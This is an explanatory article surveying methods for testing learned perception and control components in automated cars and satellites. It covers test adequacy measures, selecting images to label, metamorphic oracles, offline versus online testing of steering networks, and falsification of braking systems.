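# Testing and analysis of machine-learned perception and control in cars and satellites

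## Learned perception and control inside cars and satellites

Modern cars and satellites are cyber-physical systems, in which software repeatedly reads sensors, computes a response and moves something in the physical world. Engineers used to write all of that software rule by rule, but now replace some parts with learned components, whose behaviour results from training on data. A learned component in a car may pick out pedestrians in a camera image, and one in a satellite may compute how hard to spin the wheels that turn the spacecraft. A wrong output can injure people or end a mission, so the makers have to show beforehand that the whole system behaves acceptably, but most established methods for doing so assume hand-written software.

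Lionel Briand and his colleagues at the University of Luxembourg did much of the early research on this problem with industrial partners. Their research and later work by others are easier to follow once the reader knows how each kind of system works.

### An emergency braking loop

An automated emergency braking system brakes for the driver when a collision is close. *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms* (Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues, 2018) describes one studied with IEE, an automotive supplier in Luxembourg. A sensor measures the position and speed of objects in a cone-shaped area ahead of the car. It also computes the time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit an object if both kept their present speed and path. When that time drops below a threshold, the sensor passes the object's position to a camera-based vision component,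 which identifies the object (a pedestrian, a car, a traffic sign) and attaches a certainty. Decision logic then determines whether to brake and, if so, sends a request to the brake controller. Braking slows the car and so changes where the next camera image is taken, which makes the system a closed loop.

The learned part of such a system is usually a deep neural network (DNN) in the vision component. A DNN is a function with many layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results on. The network takes pixels as input and outputs object types, positions and certainties. During training, an algorithm runs the network on many images whose correct answers are known and gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Developers hold back some images, called the test set, to estimate how the finished network performs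 on images it was not trained on.

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) distinguish two designs in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* In one, the network only interprets the image, and ordinary software issues the commands. In the other, called end-to-end, the network turns camera images directly into a command such as a steering angle. The choice affects how the network can be tested, because a person can check whether a patch of an image is road by looking at it, but whether a steering angle was good depends on where the car ends up.

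### A satellite's attitude loop

A satellite's attitude is the direction in which it points, and attitude control keeps or changes it. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the attitude control loop on InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite that went into orbit in January 2025. The loop runs once a second. A gyroscope measures how fast the satellite is rotating about each axis. A determination module sums these rates over time to estimate the current attitude as a quaternion (four numbers that describe an orientation). The controller compares this estimate with the commanded attitude and computes a torque for each of three reaction wheels, which are small flywheels at right angles to one another. When a motor speeds up a wheel, the body of the satellite turns the opposite way, and the gyroscope measures the new rotation in the next cycle.

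InnoCube's software lets operators swap the controller. The default is a conventional proportional-derivative controller, which fits on one line:

torque = −P · sign(s) · v − D · (1 + v·v) · ω

Here s and v are the scalar and vector parts of the quaternion that describes the pointing error, and ω is the rotation rate. The P term turns the satellite towards its target, and sign(s) makes it go the shorter way round. The D term damps the rotation so that the satellite does not swing past it. Engineers tuned the basic gains by hand in simulation to about 0.004 for P and 0.015 for D, and used smaller values for the axis about which the satellite turns most easily.

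The other controller is a neural network. It receives 39 numbers, including the attitude error, the rotation-rate error, the wheel speeds and the magnetic field, many of them for both the present and the previous second. It outputs three torque commands, one per wheel. Djebko and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, which needs no list of correct answers. The network acts in a simulator, a reward function scores the results, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. All training took place on the ground, with the satellite's simulated inertia varied by up to 15% per axis so that the network would not be tuned to one exact spacecraft. On board, a separate "Safety Cage" compares telemetry with fixed limits and switches the network off if a value falls outside them.

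A learned component can do jobs other than commanding the wheels directly. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) describes a network that generates waypoints for a small satellite that must point a sensor in a given direction while keeping it away from the Sun. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry*, Fabisch, Laux and colleagues (2026) tested learned controllers alone and combined with a conventional one. The learned controllers performed about as well as the conventional baseline, but did not generalise well enough to conditions outside their training.

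The European Space Agency (ESA) is cautious about using machine learning for the whole control loop. Casasco (2026), in *Current and future developments of on-board autonomy in GNC systems at ESA*, recommends combining machine learning with existing guidance and control methods, and sees high potential for it in image processing. If ESA's missions follow that advice, the learned component in a satellite will often process camera images, as it does in a car. One such use is vision-based navigation, in which software uses images to estimate a spacecraft's position and orientation relative to another object.

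### Why methods built for code do not carry over

With ordinary software, engineers specify what a function must do, reviewers check the code against that specification, and testers choose inputs that exercise every branch. When a test fails, a programmer traces the fault to particular lines and corrects them. Almost none of these steps work for a trained network.

Nobody can turn the requirement "detect pedestrians" into a condition on pixels. A pedestrian may be a child half hidden by a parked car, someone in a wheelchair, or a dark smudge in heavy rain. In practice, the training images serve as the definition, including any gaps in what they cover.

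Reading the code of a learned component does not help either, because the component's behaviour lies in its weights, which people find very hard to interpret. Riccio, Jahangirova and colleagues (2020) point out in *Testing machine learning based systems*, a survey of 70 studies, that the code is usually a plain sequence of calls to library functions. A single test input runs all of it, so code coverage, the share of the code that a set of tests executes, reaches its maximum at once, however poor the tests. Training also has random elements, so retraining on the same data may produce a network that behaves differently.

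Briand (2022), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, sums up the difficulty as "neither specifications nor code", which fits perception better than control. A learned controller may well have a precise specification. For example, one of InnoCube's original tasks was to keep a reflector pointed to within 17 degrees of a ground station, and a simulator can check that requirement at every step, whichever controller is running. But unlike the one-line formula above, a learned controller has no readable law that an engineer could analyse, and Casasco notes that conventional spacecraft control gets its guarantees of stability and robustness from that kind of mathematics.

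The number of possible inputs also makes testing difficult. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues described the setting of their braking scenarios by precipitation, fog, road shape and visibility, which alone allow 11,242 combinations. One simulation took 1.2 minutes on average, so simulating every combination once would take more than nine days. That would cover only one choice of values for the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, heading and two position coordinates, all of which vary continuously. There are far more possible camera images, and Riccio and colleagues add that the border between valid and invalid inputs is often blurred.

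Some errors will also remain whatever the developers do, because the data are noisy and perfect generalisation from training data to new data is generally impossible. A tester who reports every wrong prediction as a bug will therefore never finish. Riccio and colleagues say that a robust system should detect when the network is uncertain and take countermeasures, and they count its inability to do so as the fault. Briand gives the example of a network that locates points on a driver's face. If a shadow causes the network to misplace one point, the software may still be able to use another for the same purpose. The network's error rate alone is therefore not enough to determine whether the system is safe enough.

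### Levels of testing and kinds of access

Riccio and colleagues define several kinds of testing, using terms that also appear in Briand's slides. Model testing runs the network in isolation, for instance to check whether a detector finds the pedestrian in an image. Integration testing combines components and looks for problems in how they interact, which can arise even when each component works alone. For example, if a pedestrian steps into the road and the car must either risk hitting them or swerve and risk a crash, the pedestrian-protection and lane-keeping functions cannot both succeed. System testing runs the complete system against its requirements, in simulation or in the field. Riccio and colleagues also list input testing, which examines the data, for example to find kinds of weather that are rare in the training images.

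Real experiments do not always fit a single test level. InnoCube's learned controller ran on a real satellite in orbit, as it would in a system test. However, Djebko and colleagues defined the starting attitude of each manoeuvre rather than measuring it, and measured later changes with the gyroscope alone. This isolated the quality of the control, as they intended, but left out errors in the satellite's absolute attitude estimate.

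Testers also differ in how much information they have about a network. A black-box test uses only inputs and outputs. A data-box test may also use the data the developers used to train and assess the network. A white-box test may use all of this plus the network's weights, the settings of the training process and the activity of individual neurons while the network runs. A car maker that buys a detector from a supplier may get only the inputs and outputs. Briand notes that data-box and white-box access are often not guaranteed in practice, which limits the use of any method that depends on them.

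### Oracles, and offline and online testing

Every test needs an oracle, a means of deciding whether the output is acceptable. Without one, a test can reveal only crashes. The usual oracle for a network compares its output with the ground truth, the correct answer for that input. Real photographs need human labellers to supply the ground truth, which is expensive, whereas a simulator can supply it automatically because it placed the objects in the scene.

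The ground truth for a steering angle can be somewhat arbitrary, because many slightly different angles would have kept the car in its lane. In recorded drives, the "correct" angle is the one the human driver used. In the simulated drives of Ul Haq and colleagues, the simulator computes it from the course of the road.

Where no ground truth exists, testers can sometimes use metamorphic tests, which rely on a known relation between inputs. For example, adding a little noise to a picture of a handwritten 5 should not change the network's answer. These tests detect inconsistent answers, but a network that is consistently wrong will pass.

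A test oracle for the whole system does not have to use pixels. In the braking study, a scenario counted as critical when the pedestrian came within 50 cm of the field of view, the vision component's certainty that it had detected a pedestrian exceeded 0.5, and the car hit the person at more than 30 km/h.

In offline testing, the network processes stored inputs, and its outputs have no effect on what comes next. Ul Haq and colleagues score steering networks in this mode by, among other measures, the mean absolute error:

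MAE = (|θ₁ − θ̂₁| + … + |θₙ − θ̂ₙ|) / n

where θ is the labelled steering angle for each of n images and θ̂ is the network's prediction. In online testing, the component runs in a loop with a simulated or real environment, and its outputs change what it senses next. The tester then watches for violated requirements, such as a car leaving its lane.

Offline and online testing can disagree because steering errors of the same average size can have different effects on the road. In a hypothetical case, one network steers one degree too far left on every image, while another alternates between one degree too far left and one degree too far right. Both have a mean absolute error of one degree, but on the road the second network's errors largely cancel, while the first network's may carry the car out of its lane. Offline testing takes far fewer resources, but when Ul Haq and colleagues compared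 the two modes, it missed many of the safety violations that online testing exposed.

### The industrial research programme

Briand's group worked at the SnT research centre of the University of Luxembourg. IEE was its main automotive partner for the work described here and paid for part of the research. Thomas Stifter, an IEE engineer, co-wrote the braking study. In the doctoral thesis *Scalable and Practical Automated Testing of Deep Learning Models and Systems*, Ul Haq (2022) thanks IEE for access to its case studies and simulators. The partnership gave the group realistic systems to test, but it is also a reason to look for independent confirmation.

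Briand drew the lessons together in a series of talks. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, Briand (2021) draws on projects with automotive partners, and the 2022 slides under the same title include a criticism of where testing research puts its effort. In *Applications of Search-based Software Testing to Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Briand (2022) argues for using optimisation algorithms to find failures. The abstract of another talk, on Saarland University's *Autonomous Systems* page, also mentions the satellite industry, where the partners were LuxSpace, a Luxembourg satellite manufacturer, and ESA.

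Not all of these projects tested learned components. Those that clearly did tested networks for cars: one that locates 27 points on a driver's face, one that classifies the direction of the driver's gaze, and three steering networks. The steering networks came from a public competition run by the online school Udacity, not from IEE.

It is less clear whether the braking study involved learned perception, because Ben Abdessalem and colleagues never state that the vision component was a trained network. They count a scenario as critical only if that component recognised the pedestrian, so they were looking for crashes that happen even though the vision worked. Their results are evidence about testing a complete vision-based system.

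With LuxSpace and ESA, the researchers mainly tested hand-designed software, including attitude control. Those projects dealt with slow simulations and checking requirements, which are also problems for learned controllers, but they provide no direct evidence of how a learned controller fails.

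## Testing a perception network on its own

A car maker's test cars can record hundreds of thousands of images for testing a pedestrian detector offline, but labelling them is expensive. If the budget covers only 1,000 images out of 100,000, the tester has to choose which 1,000 to label and then judge whether a good score on them is evidence that the detector is reliable. A network that does well on 1,000 pictures of empty, sunny motorways may still miss a child at dusk. Researchers call a test set adequate if it can expose the network's faults.

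### Faults and mispredictions

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) argue in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* that comparing two test sets by the number of errors each exposes is misleading, because many errors share a cause.

Suppose a tester labels two sets of ten images. In set A the detector misses seven pedestrians, all in dark clothing at night. In set B it misses four: one in dark clothing at night, one in a wheelchair, one half hidden by a van and one in heavy rain. Set A has the higher misprediction rate, 70% against 40%, but set B reveals three more weaknesses.

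A network's faults can't be traced to specific lines of code, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues estimated the number of distinct faults by clustering the images that a network got wrong. They ran these images through VGG-16, an older image network that turns each picture into 512 numbers describing features such as shapes and colours. They added the correct class and the wrongly predicted one to these features, compressed the result into fewer dimensions, and used an algorithm that finds dense groups. They counted each group as one fault and dropped images that fitted no group.

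To check whether the errors in a cluster shared a cause, they retrained each of two networks on its original training data plus 85% of the images in one cluster, then tested it on the other 15%. They did this for each network's ten largest clusters. The original networks had misclassified all of these images. After retraining, one network correctly classified 67% of the held-out images and 28% of the images in other clusters. For the other network, the figures were 69% and 30%. The clusters therefore reflect shared causes, but only loosely, because retraining on one cluster also corrected more than a quarter of the errors in the others.

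A count of faults also doesn't account for how common and dangerous each one is. If many people walk along unlit roads in dark clothing, set A may have exposed the most urgent problem.

### Neuron coverage

The first adequacy measures for networks were modeled on code coverage. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test image activates above a chosen threshold. If a test set activates 850 of a network's 1,000 neurons above the threshold, coverage is 85%. One finer version splits the range of values that each neuron took during training into, for example, 1,000 sections and counts how many sections the test images reach.

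Code coverage is useful because a tester cannot find a bug in a line that never runs. A branch in a program also represents a particular decision, such as what to do when an obstacle is closer than ten metres. A single neuron usually has no such meaning, and a network can give a wrong answer when each neuron's activation is ordinary but the combination is unusual. A few images are often enough to reach high neuron coverage.

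Briand takes a more precise version of the objection from Li and colleagues (2019). Code coverage assumes that inputs which run the same part of a program either all fail or all pass, and that higher coverage indicates more varied inputs. Neither assumption holds for networks, because two almost identical images can get different answers, and a more varied set of images does not necessarily raise neuron coverage.

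### Surprise adequacy

Kim and colleagues (2019) proposed comparing a test image with the training data instead. A network is likely to make more mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, so an image that produces unfamiliar neuron activations should make a better test. They called this surprise adequacy. The distance-based version is a ratio:

DSA = a / b

Here a is the distance from the new image's activations to those of the closest training image in the predicted class, and b is the distance from that training image to the closest training image of any other class. A high a/b means that the new image lies far from the training images of its predicted class, relative to how close the other classes are.

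For example, suppose a layer has only two neurons and the network labels a new image "pedestrian". The image's activations are (3, 0), and the closest pedestrian in the training data is at (1, 0), so a is 2. The training image from another class that is closest to that pedestrian is at (6, 0), so b is 5 and the ratio is 0.4. If the new image were at (5, 0) and the network still labeled it "pedestrian", a would be 4 and the ratio 0.8. The image would be near the border between the classes, where a tester would expect more errors.

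A second version, likelihood-based surprise, estimates how probable the activations are given those seen in training. To score a whole test set with either version, a tester divides the range of surprise values into buckets and computes surprise coverage, the share of buckets that contain at least one image. With 1,000 buckets, a common setting, 300 images can cover at most 30%.

Neuron coverage requires access to the network's internals, and surprise coverage also requires the training data, so neither works on a detector that a supplier delivers as a black box.

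### Geometric diversity

Geometric diversity needs only the test images and a separate network that extracts their features. Aghababaeyan and colleagues again used VGG-16 for this and rescaled each feature to lie between 0 and 1. With one row of features per image in a matrix V, the diversity of a set S is:

GD(S) = det(V · Vᵀ)

This determinant is the square of the volume spanned by the feature vectors. For two images with two features each, the volume is the area of a parallelogram. If the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), they span a square of area 1 and the diversity is 1. If the second vector is instead (0.8, 0.6), which is closer to the first, the area shrinks to 0.6 and the diversity to 0.36. If the two images have identical features, the area and the diversity are both zero.

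A single duplicate reduces the whole set's score to zero, so testers have to remove duplicates first. The set also cannot contain more images than independent features.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested whether geometric diversity tracks visible variety by starting with 100 images of one class and gradually mixing in other classes. The score rose each time they added a class. An alternative measure based on file compression barely changed, and it took about an hour to compute for a single set of 100 images.

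### How closely the measures follow faults

The comparison in Briand's slides uses MNIST, a public collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The researchers drew 60 random subsets of 300 images each. They computed each subset's adequacy scores and counted the fault clusters it hit. They calculated the Spearman correlation between the scores and the counts, which is 1 when two quantities rank the subsets in the same order and around 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

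| Measure | Spearman correlation with faults | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 0.33 | 0.013 |
| Surprise coverage | 0.25 | 0.07 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a correlation at least this strong if the two quantities were unrelated. The slides give no version for their surprise coverage figures, but the figures match those for the likelihood-based version in the paper. The distance-based version reached only 0.19.

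Both correlations are weak. Squaring them suggests that diversity accounts for roughly 11% of the variation in the fault ranking and surprise for roughly 6%. With only 60 subsets, the 95% confidence interval for diversity's correlation of 0.33 runs from about 0.1 to 0.5, so this comparison alone cannot show that diversity is the better measure.

The case for diversity rests on consistent results across many settings. Aghababaeyan and colleagues ran the same test on six pairings of a network and a dataset, with five subset sizes each. Geometric diversity had a significant positive correlation with faults in all 30 settings, compared with three for likelihood-based surprise coverage, two for basic neuron coverage and none for distance-based surprise coverage. Diversity's correlations were modest, though, between 0.25 and 0.39 for four of the six pairings.

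The fault counts are also estimates. Errors in the clustering may have hidden a stronger relationship, as the researchers suggest. But the comparison could also favour diversity, because VGG-16 supplied the features for both the diversity score and the fault clusters. The researchers checked a related concern, that diverse subsets might contain more kinds of image overall. They clustered the whole test set for two of the pairings and found no positive link between the kinds of image a subset covered and the faults it revealed. That makes the result more credible, but a fault count that did not depend on VGG-16 would be a stronger test.

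### Choosing which images to label

Diversity alone wastes labels on varied images that the network handles easily. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *DeepGD*, combine it with the network's own uncertainty, which they measure with the Gini score:

Gini = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₘ²)

where each p is the probability that the network assigns to one of m classes. If it gives "pedestrian" and "lamp post" 0.5 each, the score is 0.5. If it gives them 0.98 and 0.02, the score is about 0.04.

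DeepGD searches for a subset of fixed size that scores high on both average uncertainty and geometric diversity. It starts with 700 random subsets and recombines them over 300 generations, favouring the most uncertain images. It also replaces a few images that add little uncertainty or diversity. The search ends with a range of subsets in which the more diverse subsets have lower uncertainty. DeepGD picks the subset whose scores are closest to an ideal point, which combines the highest uncertainty and highest diversity found. Testers label the images only after this selection.

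Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared DeepGD with nine other selection methods on four public image datasets. They scored each method by the number of distinct faults its subset revealed, divided by the largest number that a subset of that size could reveal. DeepGD consistently scored highest, beating the runner-up by up to 4 percentage points and the weakest black-box method other than random selection by up to 14. Methods based on neuron coverage did poorly. DeepGD's lead over the runner-up was small, but the other methods' rankings varied between datasets, so a tester could not have known in advance which of them to trust.

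An image that the network gets wrong with 98% confidence has as low a Gini score as one it gets right with 98% confidence. This matters for safety because one of DeepGD's two objectives steers the search away from such confident errors. Uncertainty scores are also unreliable when the network is poorly trained.

A subset of images chosen for difficulty cannot show how often the network will fail on the road. If DeepGD picks 1,000 hard images and the network gets 300 wrong, the error rate in normal use is probably far below 30%. A tester who needs to estimate that rate should spend part of the labelling budget on a random sample.

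### Predicting fault detection with altered networks

A tester may also have a set of images and want to know whether it is worth labelling. *TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) adapts mutation testing to this question. In ordinary software, a tester makes copies of a program with small changes, called mutants, and checks whether the tests detect the changes. A test set that detects, or "kills", many mutants is probably good at catching real bugs too.

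A network's mutants are copies of it with altered weights or structure. A tool may add random noise to the weights, switch off some neurons or duplicate a layer. It discards copies so badly damaged that any test would reveal the damage. The score that worked best counts how many classes the test set kills for each mutant. The test set kills a class if it contains an image of that class that the original network classifies correctly and the mutant does not.

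Abbasishahkoo and colleagues give an example with four MNIST images showing the digits 3, 5, 3 and 7. The original network classifies all four correctly. One mutant misclassifies the first two, which kills two classes. Another misclassifies all four, which kills three classes because two of the images show a 3. With two mutants and ten classes, the mutation score is (2 + 3) / (2 × 10) = 0.25. In practice the images need no labels, because comparing each mutant's output with the original network's is enough.

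The raw score means little by itself. A score of 0.8 went with finding about 20% of the faults in one of the networks tested and about 80% in another. TEASMA therefore calibrates the score separately for each network, in three steps:

1. It clusters the network's errors on the labelled training images into estimated faults.
2. It draws many subsets of different sizes from the training images, computes the mutation score and the share of faults found for each, and fits a curve that links the two.
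3. It computes the mutation score of the new, unlabelled test set and reads the expected share of faults off the curve, with a margin of error.

On eight pairings of a network and a dataset, the shares of faults that TEASMA predicted test sets would find closely followed the estimated shares, with an R² of at least 0.94 (1 would be a perfect straight-line fit). The typical error was 0.09, so if TEASMA predicts that a test set will find 80% of the faults, the true share is usually about 70% to 90%. Distance-based surprise coverage, used in the same way, had a typical error of 0.17.

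These figures are far higher than the correlation of 0.33 for geometric diversity, but they come from an easier test. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues used subsets of many different sizes, and 2,000 images will nearly always both kill more mutants and reveal more faults than 100 images. On their training subsets, even distance-based surprise coverage had a correlation of at least 0.99 with faults, although it had no significant correlation in any of the 30 settings where the size was fixed. They did not include the number of images as a measure, so it is unclear how much the mutants add to counting the images.

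TEASMA also assumes that the test images resemble the training images. It assigns every new error to one of the fault clusters found in training, so it would count a new kind of failure as a familiar one. A car maker would need other evidence to use its detector in a country with different weather and road signs.

### Larger and newer networks

Most of these experiments used small images and small networks. TEASMA reports the largest test, which used a network called InceptionV3 and the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet. The typical error in that test was again 0.09. However, InceptionV3 dates from 2015, and every network in the TEASMA study is a convolutional image classifier. The results do not show how the measures would rank on the transformer-based vision models that many developers now use, or on a detector that also outputs positions.

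A more recent comparison concerns a space application. Attaoui and Pastore (2025), in *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth*, tested a network from an ESA project that labels every pixel of a Mars image as sand, bedrock, soil and so on. For such a network, an answer is rarely just right or wrong. The usual score for each class is the intersection over union:

IoU = correct pixels / (correct + wrongly included + missed pixels)

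If the network finds 80 pixels of bedrock correctly, wrongly includes 10 and misses 10, the score is 0.8.

This score needs ground truth, which the space simulators on the market often cannot supply for this task. Attaoui and Pastore therefore tried four substitutes to guide the search for difficult images: surprise adequacy, an estimate of the network's uncertainty, resistance to added noise, and consistency when the image is flipped. Flipping worked best, leading to the most varied images and the worst network performance. Retraining on those images helped as much as retraining on images found using ground truth. Attaoui and Pastore also cite several studies that found neuron activations of limited use for finding failures. Their own experiment covers one network and one kind of landscape, so it supports trying flipping elsewhere but does not establish a general ranking of the four substitutes.

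### Metamorphic oracles

The flipping test uses a metamorphic oracle. If a tester mirrors an image of a Mars landscape, the network's map of sand and rock should be mirrored too. In the standard driving example, a tester adds artificial fog to a labelled photograph of a pedestrian and expects the network still to report a pedestrian. Testers can also add rain, snow or blur, or change the brightness, so each labelled image can yield many tests without further labelling.

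Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023), in *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, stress that such tests are only as good as the relations behind them, and that choosing those relations takes knowledge of the domain. It is easy to see how the fog test could go wrong:

- Thick enough fog hides the pedestrian completely. The old label then no longer describes what anyone could see in the image, and the test reports a failure that no camera-based network could avoid.
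- Real fog thickens with distance. A filter that lays the same grey haze over the whole picture may cause errors that would not occur on a real road, or miss ones that would.
- The label should stay the same, but other outputs may not. A good detector should become less certain in fog, and a tester who demands unchanged certainty would penalise it for that.

The same relation can also be valid for one task and wrong for another. Flipping an image is valid for Martian rocks, but it turns a "turn left" sign into a "turn right" sign. Rotating an image slightly doesn't change whether it shows a pedestrian, but may change the correct steering angle. A sensible precaution is to show people a sample of the altered images and keep only the types of change for which people still give the expected answer.

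When several networks do the same job, a tester can also compare their outputs and investigate any disagreement. This method doesn't require a relation between images, but it misses any error that all the networks share.

### Adversarial and natural images

An adversarial image is one deliberately changed to make the network fail, often so slightly that a person sees no difference. Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that such changes can alter an image classifier's answer. Adversarial images are convenient for testing because the correct label is already known from the original picture. Tests with them measure how well a network withstands attacks and certain kinds of noise, and for small enough changes a mathematical proof can sometimes replace the tests.

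Natural images are ones that the camera could record in use, such as a cyclist in low sun. They matter more for everyday safety, because most failures on the road will not involve an attacker. But new natural images come without labels, which brings back the cost of labelling. Real photographs with added fog are natural only to the extent that the fog is realistic.

Results on adversarial images cannot replace tests on natural ones, because a network can do well on one kind and badly on the other. *A testing approach for dependable Machine Learning systems* therefore proposes robustness testing alongside performance, worst-case and bias testing.

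The distinction also explains much of the early enthusiasm for neuron coverage. Its developers mostly validated it on adversarial images, which tend to raise coverage. Aghababaeyan and colleagues used only natural images in their 30 settings and found little link between coverage and faults.

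## When a wrong prediction becomes a system failure

The effect of a wrong prediction depends on when it happens and how the car's other components handle it. These components absorb some errors and amplify others, so the network's error rate alone is not enough to determine whether the car is safe.

### A braking example

As an illustration, take a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) when a pedestrian steps into the road 30 m ahead. Suppose the car brakes at 8 m/s² from the moment its detector first reports the pedestrian. Its stopping distance is:

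v² / 2a = 13.9² / (2 × 8) ≈ 12.1 m

That leaves 17.9 m, which the car covers in about 1.3 seconds. If the detector processes 10 images a second, it can miss the pedestrian in 12 consecutive images and the car still stops in time. After 13 misses, the car hits the pedestrian at walking pace, and after 18, at about 38 km/h.

Suppose two detectors each process 600 images that all show a pedestrian. Detector A misses the pedestrian in every third image, a miss rate of 33%, but the car never starts braking more than 0.1 seconds late. Detector B misses the pedestrian in only 18 images, or 3%, but these are consecutive, starting when the pedestrian steps out. B would score better in an offline test, even though its misses cause a crash.

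The braking software can reverse this ranking. Suppose it brakes only after three detections in a row, so that the car does not brake for every false alarm. Detector A never produces three in a row, so the car never brakes. Judging which detector is safer therefore requires knowing how the software uses the detections.

Misses are also likely to occur in a row, because consecutive camera images are nearly identical and whatever hid the pedestrian in one image, such as glare or dark clothing, will probably hide them in the next. Treating the misses as independent would therefore underestimate the probability of a long run. With a miss rate of 10%, it would put the probability of 13 misses in a row at one in ten trillion.

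### Steering networks tested offline and online

A steering network's errors affect the car more directly, because no other software decides whether to act on them. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) cites earlier studies in which a network's mean squared error poorly predicted its performance in the field. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019) measured how often offline and online tests give different results, using two networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, and 50 simulated scenarios. A 2021 extension by Ul Haq and colleagues added a third network, Komanda, and used 90 scenarios.

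All three networks came from the Udacity competition, whose dataset has 33,808 training images and 5,614 test images from a dashboard camera. Autumn calculates how the picture is moving before predicting an angle. Chauffeur also uses the previous 100 images. Both use only a cropped part of the picture, while Komanda uses all of it.

The researchers ran the networks in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. They described each scenario by 32 attributes, including road type, weather, speed and buildings, and chose the 90 scenarios so that every pair of attribute values appeared at least once. They used each scenario in both offline and online tests, so the offline images also came from the simulator.

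A network failed a scenario online if the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre of its lane, and offline if its mean absolute error was 2.5° or more. Ul Haq and colleagues chose 2.5° because that error would carry a car at 30 km/h one metre off course in 2.7 seconds, a cautious estimate of a driver's reaction time. The calculation holds for a car moving in a straight line at 2.5° to its lane. If the front wheels stay 2.5° off, the car keeps turning and drifts further, so a stricter limit may be justified. The researchers report that halving the limit changes the counts but not their conclusions.

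| Network | Passed both | Passed offline only | Passed online only | Failed both | Verdicts differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 | 46% |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 | 63% |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 | 60% |

In nearly all the disagreements, the network looked acceptable offline but left its lane online. The first study had found the same pattern, with disagreement in 44% of scenarios for Autumn and 34% for Chauffeur. The two exceptions in the extension were borderline cases in which the road was too short for the car to drift any further.

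In one scenario the network's error stayed below 1° on every image, but these small errors added up until the car was more than 1.5 m from the centre of its lane. The offline images also follow the correct course, so they include no views of the road from a car that has already drifted.

According to the abstract of the extension, large offline errors "always" led to severe violations online. That is true apart from the two exceptions, but it is less impressive than it sounds, because the cars failed online in at least 80% of all scenarios. A bad offline score was a useful warning, but a good one gave little reassurance. For Autumn, 97% of the scenarios that failed offline also failed online, as did 75% of those that passed offline.

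Ul Haq and colleagues then looked for conditions in which the faster offline test could replace the slower online one. They ran more than 700 scenarios, which took about 350 hours, and used an algorithm to extract rules such as "on this type of road, the two verdicts agree". No rule predicted agreement with more than 71% accuracy. The clearest rule was that Autumn's offline and online verdicts disagreed about 95% of the time on curved roads.

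The percentages should not be applied to current driving models. These networks date from 2016, control only the steering and were trained on sunny footage, while the simulated scenarios included rain, snow and fog. But errors can add up when any network steers in a closed loop, even if its average score is good.

### How close a run came to failure

Whether the car collided is a yes-or-no result, which is of little use when searching for dangerous situations. Two runs without a crash get the same result even if the car stopped 10 m short in one and 10 cm short in the other.

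Signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, provides a finer measure. Each requirement gets a number, its robustness, which is positive if the run satisfies the requirement and negative if the run violates it. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, give the rules for computing it. In simplified form:

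- "The distance is at least 5 m" has the value distance − 5.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "A and B" takes the smaller of the two values, and "A or B" the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest value over the whole period, and "eventually" the largest.

For example, suppose the requirement is that the distance is always at least 5 m, and a car measures 20, 9, 6 and 8 m in turn. The margins are 15, 4, 1 and 3, so the robustness is the smallest of these, 1. If the third distance were 3 m, the robustness would be −2. A search algorithm can choose a run that scores 1 over one that scores 10, and look for worse cases nearby.

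Requirements can also cover perception and timing. One example, from *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019), is that perception must correctly classify another road user within one second of its becoming visible to the lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The paper's framework has requirements for single components and for the whole car, so a search can target sensor failures that lead to collisions. The paper points out that closed loops are designed to tolerate some errors, so an image that fools a network may have little effect on the car.

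Robustness can be misleading when a requirement combines different units. If a car has 0.5 m to spare on distance and 1.8° on direction, "and" returns the smaller number, 0.5, although the direction may be closer to its limit in practice. Testers can rescale the quantities first or keep them separate in a multi-objective search. Robustness also reflects only the worst moment of a run, not how long the danger lasted.

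### Searching only the images that matter

Even with a good measure, nobody can search all the images a car might see. There are 256^1,800,000 possible colour pictures of 1000 × 600 pixels. Falsification means searching for an input that makes a system violate its requirement. Dreossi and colleagues narrowed the search by first finding where the detector's answer affects whether the system meets its requirement, a method they call compositional falsification.

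The method was tested on a simulated car with emergency braking that approaches a stationary vehicle. Radar measures the distance exactly, but only up to 30 m. Beyond that, the car relies on a camera and an image classifier for early warning. The requirement is that the distance always stays above zero. The car starts at up to 40 mph and up to 60 m from the stationary vehicle.

The method has five steps:

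1. Replace the classifier with a perfect one and find the combinations of speed and distance that end in a collision. In these cases better perception would not help.
2. Replace it with one that is always wrong, and do the same.
3. Keep the combinations that are safe with the perfect classifier and unsafe with the wrong one. Dreossi and colleagues call these the region of uncertainty.
4. Search for pictures that the real classifier gets wrong, but only at distances in that region.
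5. Put those pictures into the complete simulation and check whether the car crashes.

The first three steps need no images, because the two artificial classifiers' answers are known in advance. These steps leave only starting distances above 30 m, since radar takes over below that.

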